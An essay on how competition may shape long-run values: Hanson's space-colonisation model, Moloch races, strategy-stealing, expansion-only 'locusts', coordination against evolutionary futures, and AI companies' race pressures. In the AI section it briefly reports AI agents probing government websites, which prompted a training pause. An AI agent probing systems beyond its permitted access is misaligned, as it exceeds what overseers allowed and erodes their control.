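The argument from small differences applies only to values that cost more as a group grows richer, and only while competition continues. A group can keep one good orchestra forever with almost no loss of its share, but if it wants an orchestra in every town, it will pay more as its towns multiply.

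### A wildfire among the stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models what unrestrained competition might do to the settlement of space. In the model, colonists land at a star, build up resources and then launch "seeds" towards other stars. Whoever arrives first at an empty star keeps it, because nobody can enforce property rights against travellers moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonists differ in their values, or their values can change, and each colony decides for itself. Hanson asked who would occupy the leading edge of settlement after a very long time.

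Suppose a typical colony at the edge waits a century and launches 1,000 seeds, four of which survive the trip. Some colonies could launch earlier with only 500 seeds, of which two would survive. Their descendants would still multiply, and they would pull ahead of everyone else. The same reasoning applies to the new leaders, so the edge settles at the highest speed that colonists can sustain, where each colony founds on average exactly one more. A colony there that spends some of its resources on music will found fewer than one on average, so its line will eventually drop out of the lead.

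The edge of colonisation is the closest the argument comes to a world where selection leaves nothing over for other purposes, but it is a thin shell, and most of the settled volume lies behind it. Hanson compared colonisation to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched, since colonists in a hurry have no use for resources that support only slow growth. In his model, colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences and rush to catch up. He left to later work the questions of whether those preferences would drift, whether colonies might coordinate, and what slower waves of colonists would do with the remaining resources. A second wave from the same origin, moving at 79 per cent of the speed of the first, would have reached about half the volume.

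The model also requires many generations of colonists. If they travel 10,000 light years in hops of 10, there are 1,000 generations for selection to act on, but only one if they make the journey in a single flight. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with a model of long-range settlement, which involves few generations, so competition within a civilization might lead to different strategies. Nobody knows which kind of travel would be practical.

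Bostrom had a different worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he imagined digital minds handing over more and more mental work to specialised programs that do it better, until no conscious person remains. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, compares digital minds losing traits that no longer help them compete to whales losing their feet. The economy might go on producing complex technology with nobody to enjoy it. Bostrom argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change what selection rewards. His scenario requires that competitors gain an advantage by doing without consciousness. If every mind that can plan and model itself is conscious, competition cannot remove consciousness without also removing abilities that competitors need.

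### Races that everyone would like to stop

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a trap in which competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something else they value. Once they have all done so, none has an edge and all are worse off. He named the force behind such traps after Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice.

Suppose ten bakeries in a town all close on Sundays, and each earns €600 a week. One starts opening on Sundays. It takes €140 of profit from the other nine and pays €50 for staff, so it earns €690. The others follow. People in the town buy no more bread than before, so each bakery ends up with its old customers, pays the €50 and earns €550. If one bakery went back to closing on Sundays, it would lose customers to the rest, so they all stay open, though every owner would prefer the old arrangement.

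*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume entirely selfish behaviour, and suggests that niceness can win if people are only 95 per cent selfish. Taken literally, 5 per cent concern for others would not prevent a race between the bakeries. An owner who counts each euro that others lose as five cents of her own would still open, because she would weigh a gain of €90 against a loss of €7. Such concern prevents a race only when the harm to others is more than twenty times the gain. A little generosity may still do more than this calculation suggests if it makes people willing to keep an agreement or to shun a neighbour who breaks one.

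The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Alexander that perfect competition is rare. The wide gaps in productivity between firms in the same industry support his claim. Most competitors have some slack, so they can take Sundays off and still survive.

Assadi gives two reasons this slack might be temporary. First, people now earn far more than they need to survive, but if there is a limit to how much wealth anyone can get from a given stock of resources, population growth could eventually bring incomes back down to subsistence. Second, technology now changes so quickly that selection rarely has time to spread the institutions that work best with any one technology. If invention slows, it may have enough time. Both are reasons for doubt, but neither shows that the slack will disappear. Population growth, for example, would have to resume and continue.

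### Stealing the winner's strategy

The town could solve its problem with a rule that closes every bakery on Sundays. Each owner would vote for it, because each prefers €600 to €550. In some forms of competition, the competitors can't agree on such a rule, because one of them has an advantage it doesn't want to give up. Whether people with good values face competitors of this kind depends on whether the strategy-stealing assumption holds. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave it that name in a 2019 essay. The assumption is that people with good values can copy any competitor's strategy for gaining resources, so their values put them at no built-in disadvantage.

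The name comes from a proof that the second player at noughts and crosses can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be second and use that strategy. An extra mark on the board never hurts, so the first player would always win too, which is impossible.

Imagine a company that wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips and a charity that wants to fill it with happy people. Both first need ships, energy and allies. The charity can build the same ships and make the same alliances as the company, and differ only in what it finally does with the galaxy.

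This can fail in several ways. The company may be willing to lie or break treaties when the charity is not. The most effective method of expansion may involve suffering, which the charity would want to avoid and the company would not care about. The charity may have fragile people to protect. It may stop to ask whether its plans are wise while the company launches its ships. Or its message may persuade fewer people. These disadvantages depend on the competitor, though, and a rival that also keeps promises or has people to protect may gain nothing from them.

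### Locusts

The hardest competitor to match would be one that values only expansion. Some futurists call such agents locusts. A locust that reaches a new star might burn all of it to reach the next one slightly sooner. The charity and the paperclip company would both hesitate to do this, because they want to have something left at the end.

Suppose the charity and the company would each keep 100 usable stars if they expanded at a moderate pace, but only 40 if they raced. They are in the same position as the bakeries, so an enforceable treaty would help both. A locust loses nothing by burning its stars, since it never wanted to use them. It might agree to divide up territory if fighting would slow it down, but it has no reason to limit burning within its own territory. Restraint by the charity wouldn't persuade it either. The remaining options are to prevent locusts from arising, keep them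 weak, or hold out against them.

Futurists disagree about how much locusts would destroy. Much depends on whether whoever reaches a star first can easily defend it. Defence may be easy because distances in space are enormous, an attacker has to bring its weapons along, and a defender can use the resources of the whole star. If there is an 80 per cent chance that defence is this easy, and locusts would take nearly everything otherwise, the expected loss is about a fifth of the future's potential value. The 80 per cent is a guess, since nobody has built the weapons involved. The most efficient structures in space might also be large and easy to hit. And if an attacker can destroy stars that it cannot capture, being easy to defend against capture will not save them.

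It is also unclear how bad a universe of locusts would be. They would need to build spacecraft, solve new problems and outwit each other, so they would probably be highly intelligent and might be conscious. They might cooperate when it benefited them, but none of this would make them kind to anyone too weak to be useful. People might judge such a world much as they judge wild nature, which contains both beauty and a great deal of pain.

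### Three ways to stop competition from deciding

Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of personalities among our descendants in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Assadi also gives coordination a central place. He defines an evolutionary future, which need not be bad, as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

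His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from an acre than foragers did, so they outnumbered foragers when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers, so most people would probably have rejected the change if they had been given the choice, but no one had the means to coordinate across continents to offer it.

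Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could ban practices that give an advantage but lead somewhere undesirable. It would have to cover the whole world because, as Alexander argued when he doubted authoritarian solutions, a society that restrains itself may lose to foreigners who don't. No such government has existed. Even if one ruled for a million years, competition could still shape nearly all of the time after it broke up. A world government could also become a tyranny, and its subjects would have no free country outside it as an example of something better.

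Separate parties could also restrain competition without a ruler if they coordinated strongly. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day. They policed the system themselves.

States find it harder to trust each other. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger one would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so the weaker one offers it 60 per cent of the disputed land. Once it holds that land, the stronger country can demand more. Each country might put a large sum in escrow that it would lose if it broke the agreement, or the two might jointly build machines to enforce it. But such a machine could contain a hidden trick. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The code had to look legitimate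 to expert readers, yet let a country get credit for dismantling fake weapons. The winner did this by changing how many bytes of the measurement the program analysed.

The last condition is a strong advantage for defence, which would let people ignore competitors without losing what they have. Foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In the far future, the expansion of the universe may move groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them.

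Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who gives each condition a 60 per cent chance gets 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 per cent. Someone who gives each an even chance gets 12.5 per cent. It takes considerable confidence in at least one of the conditions to push the figure close to zero.

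The bound is reliable only if its premise is true. Without any of the three conditions, competition would continue, but its outcome would depend on luck, on whether practices passed reliably from one generation to the next, and on whether the disadvantages of holding other values compound. People might also get roughly the future they wanted because nothing more competitive happened to arise. Assadi has good reason not to rule out an evolutionary future, but the multiplication understates how many things could prevent one.

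### Compete now, spend later

People who want more than expansion could expand as fast as anyone else for now and turn to their other aims once they are safe. Assadi raises this strategy when discussing defence, because it works only if competition eventually stops mattering.

An automated probe would already need to carry vast amounts of information about navigation, engineering and manufacture. An instruction to build concert halls once every reachable star has an owner would add almost nothing to that, and might slow the probe only slightly. Suppose it slows the probe by one part in a trillion, and the probe starts 10 light years ahead of a locust going the same way. The locust would have to travel about 10 trillion light years to overtake it. Because the universe is expanding, nothing that leaves today can ever reach galaxies more than about 16 billion light years away, so the locust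 would run out of reachable galaxies long before it caught up.

Probes that are 1 per cent slower lose the same head start after only 990 light years. Values can survive in this way only if the handicap stays below about six parts in ten billion. Carrying an instruction might slow a probe by less than that, but protecting a crew of living people would almost certainly slow it by more.

The main objection is that the instruction may not last. If each generation of probes has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing it on intact, about 37 per cent of lines will still have it after 1,000 generations, and fewer than one in 20,000 after 10,000. In the Price equation, these are losses in transmission. But computers can compare copies and correct errors, so they might pass on a fixed text with hardly any loss.

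But a civilization that keeps redesigning its machines has to do more than copy a text, because it must make sure that each new and perhaps cleverer mind still wants concert halls and understands by them roughly what its makers did. Colonists who don't care what their successors want can skip this checking and adopt each improvement immediately. If checking lowers the others' annual growth rate by 0.03 percentage points, they end up like the music lovers, with 5 per cent after 10,000 years. This advantage is limited, since a civilization that never checks its successors may be creating its own rivals. Selection could therefore favour moderate care, and values would then change slowly rather than stay fixed for ever.

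The village bakers face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They could sell reheated dough for twenty years, make a fortune and then open the bakery they had always wanted. By then they might have lost the skill or come to enjoy running a factory. Grietzer feared this kind of change in people who pursue a goal by any available means. The bakers would also have gone without good bread for twenty years. Assadi doubts that people would be willing to give up consumption now for benefits in the far future, and the colonists would have to wait far longer than the bakers.

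### AI companies and the pressure to keep up

Companies that develop AI now face a version of this problem. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported on a policy that the AI company Anthropic adopted in February 2026. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new policy it would do so only if it also had a significant lead over competitors. A critic can say that Anthropic gave up its commitment as soon as keeping it became a disadvantage. A defender can answer that a company that stops alone loses influence to others who may be less careful. Deciding between these views would require knowing what competitors would have done during a pause.

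In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about the pace and promised to match that commitment. According to the news site ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

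If the companies that support a slower pace mean what they say, they are in the same position as the bakeries on Sunday. An agreement could help them, but it would also have to bind those that disagree. On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. However, a company could still stop alone despite the competition. The Associated Press reported that same month that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites.

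### What staying competitive leaves open

The threat of bankruptcy rules out some ways of running a village bakery, but the family that runs it still has to choose among the others for its own reasons.

Colonists at the leading edge Hanson describes may have only one option. If so, a colonist who wants descendants and a colonist who wants concert halls must build the same seeds and launch them on the same day. Their different aims will still show if the race ends or a treaty becomes possible. The colonist who wants concert halls would sign a treaty that slowed everyone down and left more stars to build on, but a colonist who thought of herself only as a competitor might not see why anyone would want one.

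A harder objection is that competition changes people's aims as well as their options. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, describes how the Mormon Church gave up polygamy, which it had treated as a defining part of its religion, under intense pressure from the US government. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Forethought also suggests that liberal values may have spread because societies that held them did better economically. If so, those values could decline once AI does most of the work and human labour has no economic value.

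Competitive pressure can therefore change what people care about, and over many generations it may determine which aims people still pursue. This makes the long-run argument a serious forecast, but it doesn't give people alive now a reason to adopt the aims they expect to win. A forager who foresaw that farmers would take the valley had good reason to learn to farm, look for allies or move to an island. Although she might have guessed that her great-grandchildren would be proud of their wheat, her only reason for planting it could still be to stay near the river where she liked to fish.
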